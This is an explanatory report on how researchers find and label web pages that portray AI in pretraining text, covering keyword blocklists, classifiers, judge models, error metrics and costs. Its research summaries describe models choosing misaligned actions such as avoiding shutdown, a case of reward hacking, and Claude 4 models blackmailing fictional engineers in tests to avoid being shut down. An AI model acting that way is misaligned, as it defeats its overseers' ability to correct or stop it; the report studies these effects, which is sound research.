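# Finding and labelling documents about AI in web-scale text collections

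## Why anyone labels web text by how it portrays AI

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict text from billions of documents, most of them web pages. Some of these pages are about AI, including news reports on chatbots, research papers, product manuals, and stories in which a ship's computer turns on its crew. Researchers have begun to search training text for such pages and sort them by how the AI in them behaves, because a model may learn from them how it is expected to behave.

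### From a web crawl to a label

The text to be labelled comes from a web crawl, a large automatic download of public pages. The best-known source is Common Crawl, a small nonprofit that adds a new snapshot to its free archive about once a month. The archive goes back to 2008 and held more than 9.5 petabytes when the Mozilla Foundation published *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* in 2024. The snapshots probably underrepresent pages behind paywalls or logins, according to Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (August 2026), which drew on them.

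Before training a model on a web crawl, developers remove duplicates, junk and low-quality pages. The remaining text is the pretraining corpus, which is used for the model's first and longest stage of training. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that DCLM-Baseline, a public research corpus, keeps only 2.1% of the tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes) in its original pool. After so much filtering, the mix of AI portrayals in the corpus may be quite different from the mix on the web.

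A gardening blog might post: "Our new robot mower kills dandelions. Last Tuesday it also took out two rose bushes. Otherwise a joy." There are three common tools for deciding whether this post belongs with pages about dangerous AI.

A blocklist is a list of words or patterns whose presence flags a document. For example, a rule that pairs "robot" with "kills" flags any post containing both words. Matching words takes very little computation, and anyone can see which rule flagged a document, but the match doesn't depend on what the sentence means.

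A trained classifier is a small model that has learned from labelled examples which features of a text go with a category. It gives each text a score, and someone has to choose how high the score must be for the text to count as part of the category. If a text about a robot mower scores 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, it is labelled harmless at a threshold of 0.5 but grouped with texts about killer robots at a threshold of 0.1.

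A judge model is a large language model prompted with the definitions and the text. A capable one would probably classify the post as being about a garden machine and showing no AI pursuing goals of its own. It can apply distinctions that a word list can't express, but it is far too expensive to run on every page of a crawl. Researchers therefore often use it to label a sample, then train a small classifier to reproduce its labels.

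### How to count the mistakes

Researchers measure how often a tool is wrong by comparing its output with a reference set, a collection of documents that people have labelled. The counts below are made up and show the results of a classifier for AI-related pages on a reference set of 10,000 documents.

| | AI-related | Not AI-related | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,900 | 9,000 |
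| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all pages that are AI-related, here 500 of 10,000, or 5%. Recall is the share of AI-related pages that the classifier flags, here 400 of 500, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged pages that are AI-related, here 400 of 1,000, or 40%. The false positive rate is the share of pages unrelated to AI that the classifier flags, here 600 of 9,500, or about 6.3%.

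Even with a false positive rate that low, most of the flagged pages are not about AI, because pages on other subjects outnumber AI pages nineteen to one. The false positive rate alone is therefore a poor measure of a search for something rare.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.53. F1 is low if either figure is low, so a classifier that flagged every page would have an F1 below 0.10 despite perfect recall. Lowering a classifier's threshold raises recall and usually reduces precision, so a single pair of figures reflects the chosen threshold as much as the classifier itself.

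### Self-fulfilling misalignment

An AI system is aligned when it acts as its developers and users legitimately intend, and misaligned when it acts against that intent in pursuit of other goals. In March 2025, the DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner, writing under a pen name, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025) that training a powerful model to predict a blog post about powerful models having bad goals makes it more likely to adopt bad goals. A model will learn that deception exists anyway, but Turner told a commenter that training on text in which AIs deceive might strengthen whatever in the model produces deception.

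This hypothesis holds that portrayals of AI in the training text shape the model's conduct, and that most portrayals of AI on the web are bad. Experiments can test the first claim, but testing the second requires labelling the text.

Commenters quickly found weaknesses. Turner had cited an analysis that traced a model's stated wish to stay switched on to the training passages that most influenced it. The top passage was a script featuring HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Bronson Schoen pointed out that the second described a man dying of thirst who encounters a snake. Because that scene contains no AI, even the most thorough filter for AI text would leave it in the corpus, and the model could still learn from it that creatures try to stay alive.

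In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, AI Futures Project accepts the basic idea but doubts that it drives the behaviour of real models. It cites an experiment in which documents made a model more prone to reward hacking, or gaming the measure of success. The experimenters added those documents by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that affects a model much more than the same text would in the middle of a corpus. Even simple post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, then removed most of the tendency. Turner, too, called the hypothesis "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

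### The controlled test

To answer the objection about fine-tuning, researchers have to put the documents into pretraining itself. Tice, Radmard and colleagues did this in *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026). They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of DCLM text and then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality material.

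The four models' training data differed only in its AI-related text. One model got the corpus unchanged. For the second, the group removed the 9.30% of pretraining documents that matched a blocklist of AI terms and repeated other documents to fill the gap. The other two got the full corpus plus about 1% of synthetic documents, which other language models wrote in formats such as news articles, papers and film summaries. These documents described AIs in high-stakes situations taking a misaligned action for one model, and choosing the aligned action, often after considering the alternative, for the other.

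The test had 4,174 questions. Each put the model in the position of an AI choosing between an aligned action and a tempting but misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. The group drew 2,671 questions from articles, blog posts and podcasts about AI safety, and generated the synthetic documents from those same questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether any effect extends beyond the situations in the added text. The figures are the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

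| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus as it was | 45% | 40% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment documents added | 9% | 6% |

The large effect in the bottom row carried over to the textbook questions, but the rise from 45% to 51%, which is the self-fulfilling misalignment, did not. On those questions, the model trained on five billion extra tokens about treacherous AIs was no worse than the model trained without them.

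The effect also depends on when the model sees the documents. When Tice and colleagues added misalignment documents only in the later, higher-quality stage of training, misaligned choices rose to 67% on article questions and 60% on textbook questions. A separate model, trained on such documents only in a short extra round after that stage, reached 74% and 68%. So bad portrayals can affect behaviour outside the scenarios they describe if the model is trained on them late. After post-training, the model that had seen misalignment documents throughout chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on the plain corpus, which the hypothesis does not predict. The alignment documents still helped after post-training. When the prompt also asked for good behaviour, the model trained on them chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, against 34% for the plain-corpus model.

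The 31% figure bears most directly on labelling, but it is hard to interpret. The blocklist removed favourable, neutral and hostile text about AI, along with many pages on software, biology and military affairs. The 14-point drop is the effect of removing all of this text, and the effect of negative portrayals can't be separated out because nobody had sorted the natural text by portrayal. On separate personality tests, the filtered model's answers were closer to random chance, which the researchers attributed to a poor grasp of what an AI system is supposed to be like. They could also afford only one training run per condition, so the margins of error cover changes in question wording but not variation between training runs.

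### Larger models

Tomek Korbak and colleagues tried the same synthetic documents on a model the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model, in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, one copy of the model got 340 million tokens of alignment documents, a second got as many tokens of misalignment documents, and a third got neither. All three then went through training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

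On the multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order. The gaps between them were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. On chat tests, the two sets of documents mostly gave similar results, but the model with misalignment documents did better on one test of concern for human well-being, and the model with alignment documents did better on a blackmail scenario. On agent tests, where a model carries out tasks with tools, the averages did not differ significantly.

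On the chat tests, the model behaved at least as well after training on either set of documents as it did without them. OpenAI suggests that text about alignment may help by making the subject salient, whatever the AI in the story does. If so, a page's topic would matter more than how it portrays AI, and an elaborate scheme for telling good AIs from bad ones would capture the less important variable. The evidence is thin, though. The team used one kind of document at one point in training, and acknowledged that 340 million tokens may be too few.

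Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers in tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues concluded that safety training had not covered such situations, so the model fell back on expectations from pretraining, most likely from science fiction. As evidence, they showed that the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

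They then trained models on newly generated stories in which an AI acts in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written statement of the character it wants Claude to have. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories lowered misalignment significantly, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, they added about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to other documents about the constitution, and misbehaviour fell by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with training on those documents alone. The best large mixture of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The advantage of training on constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward.

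None of this shows that science fiction caused the blackmail, because Anthropic did not retrain the model without it. The improvement from good stories fits that explanation, but such stories would also help a model that had merely lacked guidance. Tice and colleagues had found that old novels rewritten to include a kindly AI companion helped far less than documents about specific high-stakes choices. Anthropic's stories may have worked better because they narrated the AI's reasons and inner state, but Kutasov and colleagues say they do not know what makes a story effective. The two companies' later training also differed, since Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour and OpenAI's rewarded correct answers.

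Work from the second half of 2026 suggests that the effect is real but easy to override. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on 190 million tokens about a fictional trading charter, then fine-tuned them on examples that fitted both the charter and pure profit-seeking. The models followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples clearly favoured profit, the rate fell to 13%, though the models still endorsed the charter in conversation.

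In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found, by contrast, that values present from the start of pretraining changed a model's choices in unfamiliar dilemmas, while the same material added only at the end did not. Their models had at most 3 billion parameters. It is still unknown whether the unselected, scattered portrayals in ordinary web text have a comparable effect on the largest models.

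### Which mistakes matter

Developers who take the hypothesis seriously can remove text, add text, or measure what a corpus contains. A classifier good enough for one of these tasks can be useless for another.

A filter needs recall above all. *DETER* (2026), a study of suppressing medical knowledge in models, notes that documents the filter misses stay available for ordinary training, while false alarms remove text worth keeping. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, also removed medical text. They lowered the classifier's threshold to raise recall, which reduced precision, and found that even a poor classifier can work this way if the training run is large enough.

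Tice and colleagues accepted the same tradeoff with AI text. General ability fell slightly, averaging 0.48 on seven benchmarks against 0.49 without filtering. But false alarms do a kind of harm here that they don't do in medical filtering, because a crude filter removes documents about well-behaved AIs along with those about badly behaved ones, and the documents about well-behaved AIs helped most.

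Someone who wants to add favourable web pages to a training mix has the opposite priorities. If the classifier misses a favourable page, there may be others to use, but a wrongly chosen page can add a scheming AI to the portrayals the model is meant to imitate. It is uncertain how much harm that does. The 164 contrary examples in the trading experiment suggest that precision should be strict, but they were fine-tuning examples rather than documents. In OpenAI's chat tests, whole batches of the "wrong" documents did no visible harm.

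Classifier errors matter less when annotating documents than when removing them. Minder and colleagues scored about 500 million documents with a classifier for harmful content (not for portrayals of AI) and inserted a short moral reflection into each one that scored 3 or more out of 5. They deliberately did the same to an equal volume of harmless text. A false positive only adds an unnecessary comment, and the page stays in the corpus.

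An audit can tolerate classification errors if those in opposite directions cancel. A classifier that misses 300 AI pages and wrongly flags 300 others gets the overall share exactly right, though it would make a bad filter. The classifier in the table of made-up counts flags 1,000 pages when only 500 should be flagged, so counting its flags would give twice the true prevalence.

In a large related audit, Pew Research Center estimated how much of the web was written by AI, using 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 crawls. In the 2026 samples, about 10% of .com pages and 1% of .gov pages showed signs of AI authorship. In the January 2021 crawl, nearly two years before ChatGPT, the figures were 1.09% and 0.41%. Most of those early detections are presumably false positives, so they provide a baseline for the later figures, which are far higher for .com pages but only slightly higher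 for .gov pages.

There is no such clean period for portrayals of AI, because people wrote about murderous robots long before the web existed. An audit of portrayals therefore has to estimate its error rates from pages that people have labelled, and those pages have to be a fair sample of the corpus. The 529 documents that Tice and colleagues labelled to test their blocklist came mainly from pages with science-fiction terms and from collections of writing on AI safety. That sample is suitable for checking recall, but not for estimating how common hostile portrayals are on the web.

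## Deciding what counts as a document about AI: keyword filters

Before researchers can label how a page portrays AI, they need a rule for deciding which pages are about AI. A page that meets the rule is an AI-related document, whether the AI in it is real or imagined. At least three rules are reasonable, and each selects a different set of pages.

The loosest rule counts any page that mentions AI. A stricter one requires AI to be the main topic. A third counts pages that show an AI doing something, such as answering a question, refusing an order or steering a ship. A novel about a divorce in which a chatbot gives one piece of bad legal advice meets the third rule but not the second, while a history of neural network research may meet the second but not the third.

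| Page | Mentions AI | AI is the main topic | Shows an AI acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper on electrical transformers | No | No | No |
| Article naming the artist Ai Weiwei | No | No | No |
| Company page with an AI chatbot in the footer | Yes | No | No |
| Robot vacuum review | Depends on the wording | Arguable | Yes, if the vacuum counts as AI |
| Story about a golem | No | No | Yes, if a clay servant counts as AI |

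Keyword filters can mistake documents on other subjects for documents about AI, even when a human reader would have no trouble telling them apart. A paper on another subject may match because it contains "transformer", which is also the name of the neural network design behind most language models. A page about the artist Ai Weiwei may match because his surname has the same two letters as the abbreviation "AI".

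A website footer that mentions a chatbot is a real mention of AI, but it is almost useless for finding documents about AI. A dentist's website may repeat the footer on two hundred pages about fillings, so a count of pages that mention AI would jump whenever a popular website builder added a chat button.

The vacuum review is harder to classify because people don't agree on which machines count as AI. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that the term "AI" has no fixed descriptive meaning, yet calling something AI can still lend it prestige or suggest that it has intelligence and agency. Reviews of two vacuums with the same sensors could therefore differ in whether they mention AI, depending on what the manufacturer printed on the box.

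If the worry is that a model learns from stories how artificial servants treat their makers, a story about a golem that runs amok is relevant, even though a golem is a clay figure that comes to life in Jewish folklore and has no electronics. Tice and colleagues took this view when they labelled documents for their pretraining experiment. They grouped AI misalignment with any intelligent non-human entity in conflict with humans, which includes a violent golem but not an obedient one.

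The hypothesis that portrayals of AI shape a model's conduct is mostly about pages that show AIs acting or predict how they will act. A keyword filter can only check whether a page contains certain words, so its users assume that nearly every page of interest contains at least one of them.

### The 685 terms

Tice and colleagues wrote their blocklist by hand, adding terms that tended to appear in writing about misaligned AI, such as "superintelligence" and "The Terminator". They wanted a corpus with as little text about AI as possible, so they favoured recall over precision. The list has nine categories.

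| Category | Terms | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent entities | 128 | ai, robot, autonomous system | Pair |
| Negative verbs | 172 | kills, manipulates, deceives | Pair |
| Negative adjectives | 112 | dangerous, misaligned, evil | Pair |
| Negative nouns | 19 | goals, consciousness | Pair |
| Existential-risk terms | 33 | existential risk, extinction | Pair |
| Science-fiction agents | 32 | HAL 9000, Skynet, GLaDOS | Instant |
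| AI safety organisations | 29 | MIRI, Redwood Research | Instant |
| AI laboratories | 9 | OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind | Instant |
| General AI terms | 151 | LLM, RLHF, transformer | Instant |

The filter searches the full text of a document and ignores case. If it finds any of the 221 instant terms, it flags the document. Otherwise, it flags the document only if one of the 128 entity terms and one of the 336 terms in the other four pair categories both appear anywhere in the text. There are 43,008 such pairs.

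The filter would remove a school newsletter containing the invented sentence "Our robot scored two goals in the final", because "robot" is on its list of entities and "goals" is on its list of negative nouns. "Goals" is presumably listed to catch discussion of an AI's objectives, but the rule also matches goals scored in a game.

A short story might include the line "The house decided that Daniel would not be leaving, so it locked the doors and let the air run out." Readers would recognise the house as a murderous machine, but the sentence contains no instant term, and adding "house" to a list of intelligent entities would flag property advertisements across the web. The filter therefore keeps the story unless a word like "robot" appears elsewhere in it, which is why searching the full text helps.

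It also causes false positives in long documents, where both words are more likely to appear by chance. An anthology might have a robot in one story and a dangerous staircase in another, two hundred pages apart. Requiring the two words to be close together would reduce the problem.

Ignoring capitals causes other false matches. "Anthropic" is an AI company, but cosmologists write about the anthropic principle, which concerns why the universe permits observers. "LLM" can mean a large language model or a master's degree in law. "MIRI" is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but Miri is also a city in Malaysia. All of these are instant terms, so a single match is enough for the filter to remove a cosmology lecture, a law school prospectus or a hotel guide.

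The filter probably matches whole words only. The letters "ai" occur inside "said", "again" and "email", so if it also matched parts of words, it would flag almost any page containing "dangerous" or "goals", and far more than the 9.30% of pretraining documents it did flag. It flagged 7.88% in the later, higher-quality stage of training. By comparison, the blocklist in EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, built to find hazardous biology, removed about 10% of the training data.

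The filter handles the five awkward pages badly. It removes the paper on electrical transformers outright. It also removes a profile of Ai Weiwei if the profile calls his work "dangerous", because his surname counts as an intelligent entity. One word from the negative list is enough to remove the vacuum review. The filter removes the dentist's page if the footer says "AI" and the text warns of dangerous infections. The golem story is the only one of the five with a plausible rebellion, but the filter keeps it unless "golem" is among the 128 entity terms.

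Pairs of terms accounted for most of the flagged documents, ahead of general AI terms. But technical terms such as "machine learning", "transformers" and "neural networks" dominated the twenty most common triggers. This is possible because pair matches can spread over thousands of combinations, while a few technical terms recur constantly. One pair in the top twenty was "agents" with "risk". AI researchers call a system that acts on its own an agent, but insurers, toxicologists and epidemiologists also write about agents and risks. This may partly explain why biology and ecology were among the main subjects of the flagged text.

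Deciding whether a page is about AI is hard, even with a judge model's help. Tice and colleagues published a few of the flagged pages that GPT-5.1, acting as the judge, had also picked out. One reports on a public meeting about military ethics and mentions a robot that finds land mines. Another is a podcast transcript, most of it an advertisement for a free networking course. Near the end, the guest says that humans would be in "genocidal conflict" with any other species as intelligent as themselves, but the published excerpt doesn't mention AI.

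### A perfect score

The 529 labelled test documents ranged from pages unrelated to AI to rare examples of AIs behaving well. Tice and colleagues put 230 of them in the misalignment category. They aimed for a filter that would catch all 230 while flagging less than 10% of the training data.

If a filter had caught all 230 pages in a random sample of all such text on the web, that would be good evidence that it missed less than about 1.3%. At a miss rate of 1.3%, the chance of seeing no misses in 230 pages would be 0.987^230, or about 5%.

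But the team required the list to have perfect recall on the documents used to build it, and could keep adding terms until it did. Measuring how often the list fails requires testing it on new documents.

The choice of documents is a bigger problem. They came mainly from pages found by searching for science-fiction terms and from writing on AI safety, including posts on the forum LessWrong. The blocklist contains many science-fiction terms, and LessWrong writers routinely use words like "misaligned", so the filter was likely to catch these documents. The story of Daniel's house would never have entered the test, because the collection methods missed the same kinds of documents as the filter. The 230 pages are a fair test of the filter on fiction with famous robots and on specialist writing, but they provide very little evidence about how it handles sermons, children's stories or jokes.

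The 10% ceiling doesn't guarantee much precision either. Nobody knows what share of the corpus is about AI, but if it were 3% and the rules flagged the full 10%, at most 30% of the flagged documents could be about AI. Tice and colleagues say their rules are probably unsuitable for production training runs.

A better way to test recall is to label a random sample of the documents that the filter did not flag, then scale up the number of misses to estimate the total. This is tedious for a rare category because nearly all of the sampled pages will be irrelevant, but it can turn up kinds of text that nobody thought to search for.

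### Posts that never say what they are about

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, ran two such audits while studying disputes about AI on Reddit, a site made up of user-run discussion communities. They collected 931,640 posts from 25 communities, four for general discussion of AI and 21 for supporting it, opposing it or arguing about it.

They originally planned to select posts using keywords such as "AI slop", "clanker", "AI bro" and "luddite". A strict rule kept a post if it contained either a direct conflict phrase or both an AI term and a context word. Of 382 posts sampled from the 21 combative communities, the strict rule kept 113 (29.6%) and a more permissive version kept 156 (40.8%).

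Keyword filters can miss posts whose connection to AI is clear only from context. In a community for people who hate AI art, someone can post "look at the hands on this one" under a picture, and other members will understand without seeing the words "AI art". Zhang and colleagues found that the conflict over AI was often in the community's name, a title, an image, a meme or an allusion, so they dropped the keywords and kept every post from the selected communities.

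The 29.6% figure is a retention rate, not recall, because some of the 382 posts may have had nothing to do with AI. Recall on the relevant posts could be higher. Reddit posts are also short, and a long web page has more chances to include a keyword. Still, the strict rule would have discarded about 70% of the posts from subreddits dedicated to AI.

Selecting by source brings in irrelevant posts and misses every argument about AI that happens elsewhere. It also still involved keywords, since the team found candidate communities partly by searching Reddit for terms like "clanker", "AI art theft" and "poison AI". They then read each community's description and 20 of its posts. Keywords don't need to be as accurate for this purpose, because a term only has to occur somewhere in a community and a person checks the result.

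Another part of the study covered posts about concrete actions against AI, such as altering images to confuse a model trained on them, or setting a tarpit, which traps a web crawler in an endless maze of generated pages. The team searched all 931,640 posts for 62 patterns covering 46 known tools and actions, which produced 23,913 candidates. A judge model, GPT-5.4-mini, classified only 3,312 of these (13.9%) as containing a real action. The patterns included tool names like Mist, Cara and Hive, which also have other uses, and broad words like "lawsuit" and "copyright", which the team kept to avoid missing relevant posts.

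The patterns still missed many actions. The team ran the same judge model on 2,000 random posts that matched no pattern, and it found actions in 31 of them (1.55%). Across the roughly 908,000 unmatched posts, that rate implies about 14,000 missed actions. With 3,312 found, overall recall would be about 19%.

That estimate is rough because the team had checked the judge model against human labels only on posts that matched the keywords. Agreement was good there, but it may be different on unmatched posts. If the model wrongly labelled just 1% of unmatched posts as containing an action, about 20 of the 31 would be false positives, and true recall could be well above 19%.

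The keyword list's estimated recall varied widely by kind of action. It was 1.00 for image-altering tools and tarpits, which have distinctive names, but 0.09 for opting out of AI training and 0.02 for a category of other actions, which lack such names.

A keyword filter can find stories that name HAL 9000 or Skynet as easily as it finds documents that name a tool such as Nightshade. It will probably miss more of the stories that show an AI deceiving its owner or resisting shutdown but don't use a well-known name, because an author can describe that behaviour in any words.

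### Counting exact phrases

Exact matching is the right tool when the wording itself is the object of study. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, investigated whether chatbot stock phrases like "as an AI language model" are common on the web or enter through later training, so a paraphrase would have been a false match.

Šekrst counted phrases in two pretraining corpora, the Pile and the newer Dolma, with infini-gram, an index that can look up any string in trillions of tokens. The search is case-sensitive, so Šekrst added the counts for "As an AI" and "as an AI", and did the same for straight and curly apostrophes. Two post-training collections, one of example conversations and one of pairs of better and worse answers, were much smaller, so Šekrst searched their text directly. The figures are occurrences per billion tokens.

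| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Example conversations | Answer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as an AI language model | 0.00 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| I am an AI | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| I don't have feelings | 2.36 | 2.94 | 175 | 203 |
| I don't have time | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The phrase never occurs in the Pile's 383 billion tokens, and it is nearly ten thousand times as dense in the example conversations as in Dolma. No plausible counting error could explain that gap. Šekrst estimated the size of the post-training collections from their character counts, but other reasonable estimates would only change the figure of 2,664 to between 2,398 and 2,931. The last column includes rejected answers as well as preferred ones, so it shows that the phrase was present, not that anyone wanted the model to use it.

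Phrases that also occur in ordinary life are harder to interpret. "I cannot feel" appears more than 34,000 times in Dolma with a capital I, but many of those sentences are probably about physical numbness, as in "I cannot feel my legs". Similarly, "I don't have feelings" could be a chatbot describing itself or a person talking about an ex. Even an exact count of a phrase therefore doesn't show how often it is used in a particular sense.

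Raw totals can mislead too, because collections differ in size. Šekrst also searched for reported speech such as "the chatbot said" and "the AI responded", and found 1,415 instances in Dolma and 138 in the Pile. Dolma has about ten times as many instances but is almost seven times as large, so its rate per billion tokens is only about one and a half times as high. Both totals are minimums, because writers have many other ways to report what a machine says.

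Šekrst wrote several search patterns to find generated text in which models refer to themselves as AI. The narrowest missed "No, I'm just a computer" because it matched only "AI" and "language model". Of 452 flagged outputs checked by hand, 19 (4.2%) were false positives, nearly all caused by "model" used in another sense. That precision is excellent by the standards of web filtering, but the outputs were short answers to prompts about machine minds, where "model" usually means an AI.

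### Finding the words nobody thought of

A longer keyword list would help with everything except exact phrases, but people are bad at writing one. King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, asked 43 people, mostly politics students at a selective college, for keywords that would pick out posts about Obamacare from 10,000 tweets containing "healthcare". The median person listed eight, and no two people wrote the same list. Together they listed 149 different words, and 66% of them were each listed by only one person. In a second task, on the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings, the figure was 59%.

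Anyone shown the words would have recognised nearly all of them as relevant. King and colleagues attribute the failure to a known memory effect in which recalling a few items from a set makes the rest harder to recall.

The choice of keyword list also changed the answer to a simple research question. King and colleagues used each person's Boston keywords to collect tweets from the same pool, then scored their tone with a fixed dictionary of positive and negative words. Although everyone had followed the same instructions, some lists led to the conclusion that the public conversation was very negative, while others made it look fairly positive because they included the language of solidarity and heroism.

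Researchers measuring how the web portrays AI can safely select pages by keyword only if the keywords are unrelated to what they measure. The blocklist of Tice and colleagues fails that condition by design. Apart from its instant terms, it accepts a page about AI only if the page also contains a word from one of its mostly negative categories. Someone who collected pages this way and reported that most of them were gloomy would be reporting a property of the list.

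King and colleagues propose that a computer suggest keywords and a person choose among them. Suppose a researcher has 500 stories about treacherous machines (the reference set) and 100,000 unsorted stories (the search set). The procedure has four steps.

1. Train several classifiers to guess which set a story came from.
2. Run them on the search set. Every story there belongs to the search set, so a classifier that assigns one to the reference set has made a mistake. The mistakes are useful because they are stories that resemble the 500. Put a story in the target group if even one classifier makes this mistake about it.
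3. Compare the target group with the rest of the search set, word by word. A word in 5 of 10 target stories and 15 of 50 others goes on the target list, because 50% is more than 30%. Rank the words by how well they separate the groups.
4. Show both lists to the researcher, who picks the useful words, adds them to the search and runs the procedure again.

The ranking in step 3 uses a score with a simple form. Say a word occurs in n stories, t of them in the target group, and is absent from m stories, u of them in the target group. With C(n, t) for the number of ways to choose t items from n, the score is

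1 / [(n + 1) × C(n, t)] × 1 / [(m + 1) × C(m, u)].

In an example with four target stories and four others, "mainframe" appears in all four target stories and none of the others, so its score is 1/5 × 1/5, or 0.04. "Door" appears in two of each, so its score is 1/30 × 1/30, or about 0.001. "Mainframe" ranks far higher, and the researcher can find it in the ranking without having to think of it first.

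King and colleagues tested the method on the Boston tweets, using two simple classifiers, one pass and no human choices. Its best 145 words found about as many relevant tweets as the 145 words from all 43 people combined, with much better precision. However, it also put "tsarnaev", the bombers' surname, on the list of words for unrelated tweets. A person should stay involved because they would notice such an error immediately.

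The suggestions become less precise when relevant documents are rare. Relevant tweets made up about 30% of the search set in the main test, and when King and colleagues reduced that to 1%, precision collapsed after the first few words. Stories about treacherous machines are probably rarer than that in a web crawl, so a researcher would first have to narrow the search set, perhaps to fiction. The suggestions also depend on the reference set. If it holds only LessWrong posts and stories about famous robots, the classifiers will favour similar documents, and the story of Daniel's house will turn up only if its other vocabulary is similar.

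### Vocabulary drift

Even a good keyword list gets worse over time, because people change what they call things. King and colleagues describe how Chinese social media sites began to censor Ai Weiwei's name after his arrest in 2011. Users switched to "AWW", or to the Chinese word for love, which sounds like "ai", so a search for his name missed their later posts about him.

The vocabulary people use to complain about AI changes quickly, even though they have no censor to evade. Zhang and colleagues list several recent coinages: "clanker" for an AI system, "AI bros" for its promoters, and "cogsucker" for someone attached to a chatbot. A post that says "the clankers got my job" contains neither "AI" nor "robot". All three terms are insults, so a keyword list without them misses hostile posts in particular, and the remaining text looks friendlier to AI than it should. King and colleagues make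 the same point about American politics, where supporters of gay marriage came to call it "marriage equality", a term that carries an opinion along with its topic.

Old words also acquire new senses. According to *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), "slop" dates from around 1400 and later came to mean animal feed. In the 2010s, forum users applied it to lazy films and other culture, and after image generators arrived, to AI pictures. Cambridge Dictionary added a definition mentioning AI in June 2025. A filter for "slop" would be more precise on a recent crawl, where it would find many complaints about AI, than on one from 2015, where it would find pages about pig farming and films.

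Product names can make a keyword filter miss relevant documents or match irrelevant ones. A review may praise Claude or Gemini without calling it an AI, so a list that lacks the name will miss the review. But adding "gemini" also brings in horoscopes, and adding "claude" brings in pages about Claude Monet. Whoever maintains the list must decide whether to add each new model's name, and a list written before the model's release can't include it.

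Drift is most damaging when researchers compare crawls from different years. If a fixed list flags a smaller share of pages in 2026 than in 2023, people may be writing less about AI, or they may be using new words for it. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by labelling a fresh random sample of unflagged pages from each crawl. They can then add any pages about AI that the list missed to the reference set for the next round of term discovery.

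## Turning a language model's judgments into a classifier cheap enough for billions of pages

A judge model can usually distinguish a story in which a computer kills its crew from one in which it rescues them, which a keyword list can't do. But running a judge model over the web is expensive, because a billion pages of 1,000 tokens each add up to a trillion tokens.

AI companies charge by the token, at half price for batches of work that can wait. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the batch price for a million input tokens as $4 with Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest widely available model, and $0.05 with Claude Haiku 5.5, its cheapest. A trillion input tokens would therefore cost $4 million with Fable and $50,000 with Haiku. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.10 per million, or $100,000 per trillion.

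The judge also has to read its instructions with every page and write an answer. Repeated instructions are cheap because Anthropic charges much less for text it has recently processed. A thousand tokens of definitions would add about $5,000 to the Haiku bill. But a 200-token explanation for each label would double the bill for reading the pages, because output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens.

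Small models need far less computing time. An encoder is a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers instead of continuing it, and a classifier can work from those numbers. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that running an encoder with about 110 million parameters over 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 hours on H100 chips, or 400 hours per trillion tokens. In *Edu-QuRating* (2026), a student classifier with 4 billion parameters scored 322 million documents in about 2,300 GPU-hours, or roughly 7,100 GPU-hours per billion documents.

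*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) describes fastText, which needs even less compute, as the prevailing choice for filtering training text. FastText stores a short list of numbers for each word and word pair, averages the lists for a page and computes a weighted sum of the result. With lists of 100 numbers, that takes a few hundred additions per word, while an encoder with 110 million parameters needs about 220 million operations per token.

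| Reader | Work for a billion pages | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 trillion tokens at $4 per million | $4,000,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 trillion tokens at $0.10 per million | $100,000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 trillion tokens at $0.05 per million | $50,000 |
| Student with 4 billion parameters | 7,100 GPU-hours | $21,000 |
| Encoder with 110 million parameters | 400 GPU-hours | $1,200 |
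| fastText | 560 hours on one processor core | $28 |

The last three costs assume $3 per GPU-hour and 5 cents per CPU core-hour. The fastText row also assumes a speed of 500,000 tokens per second.

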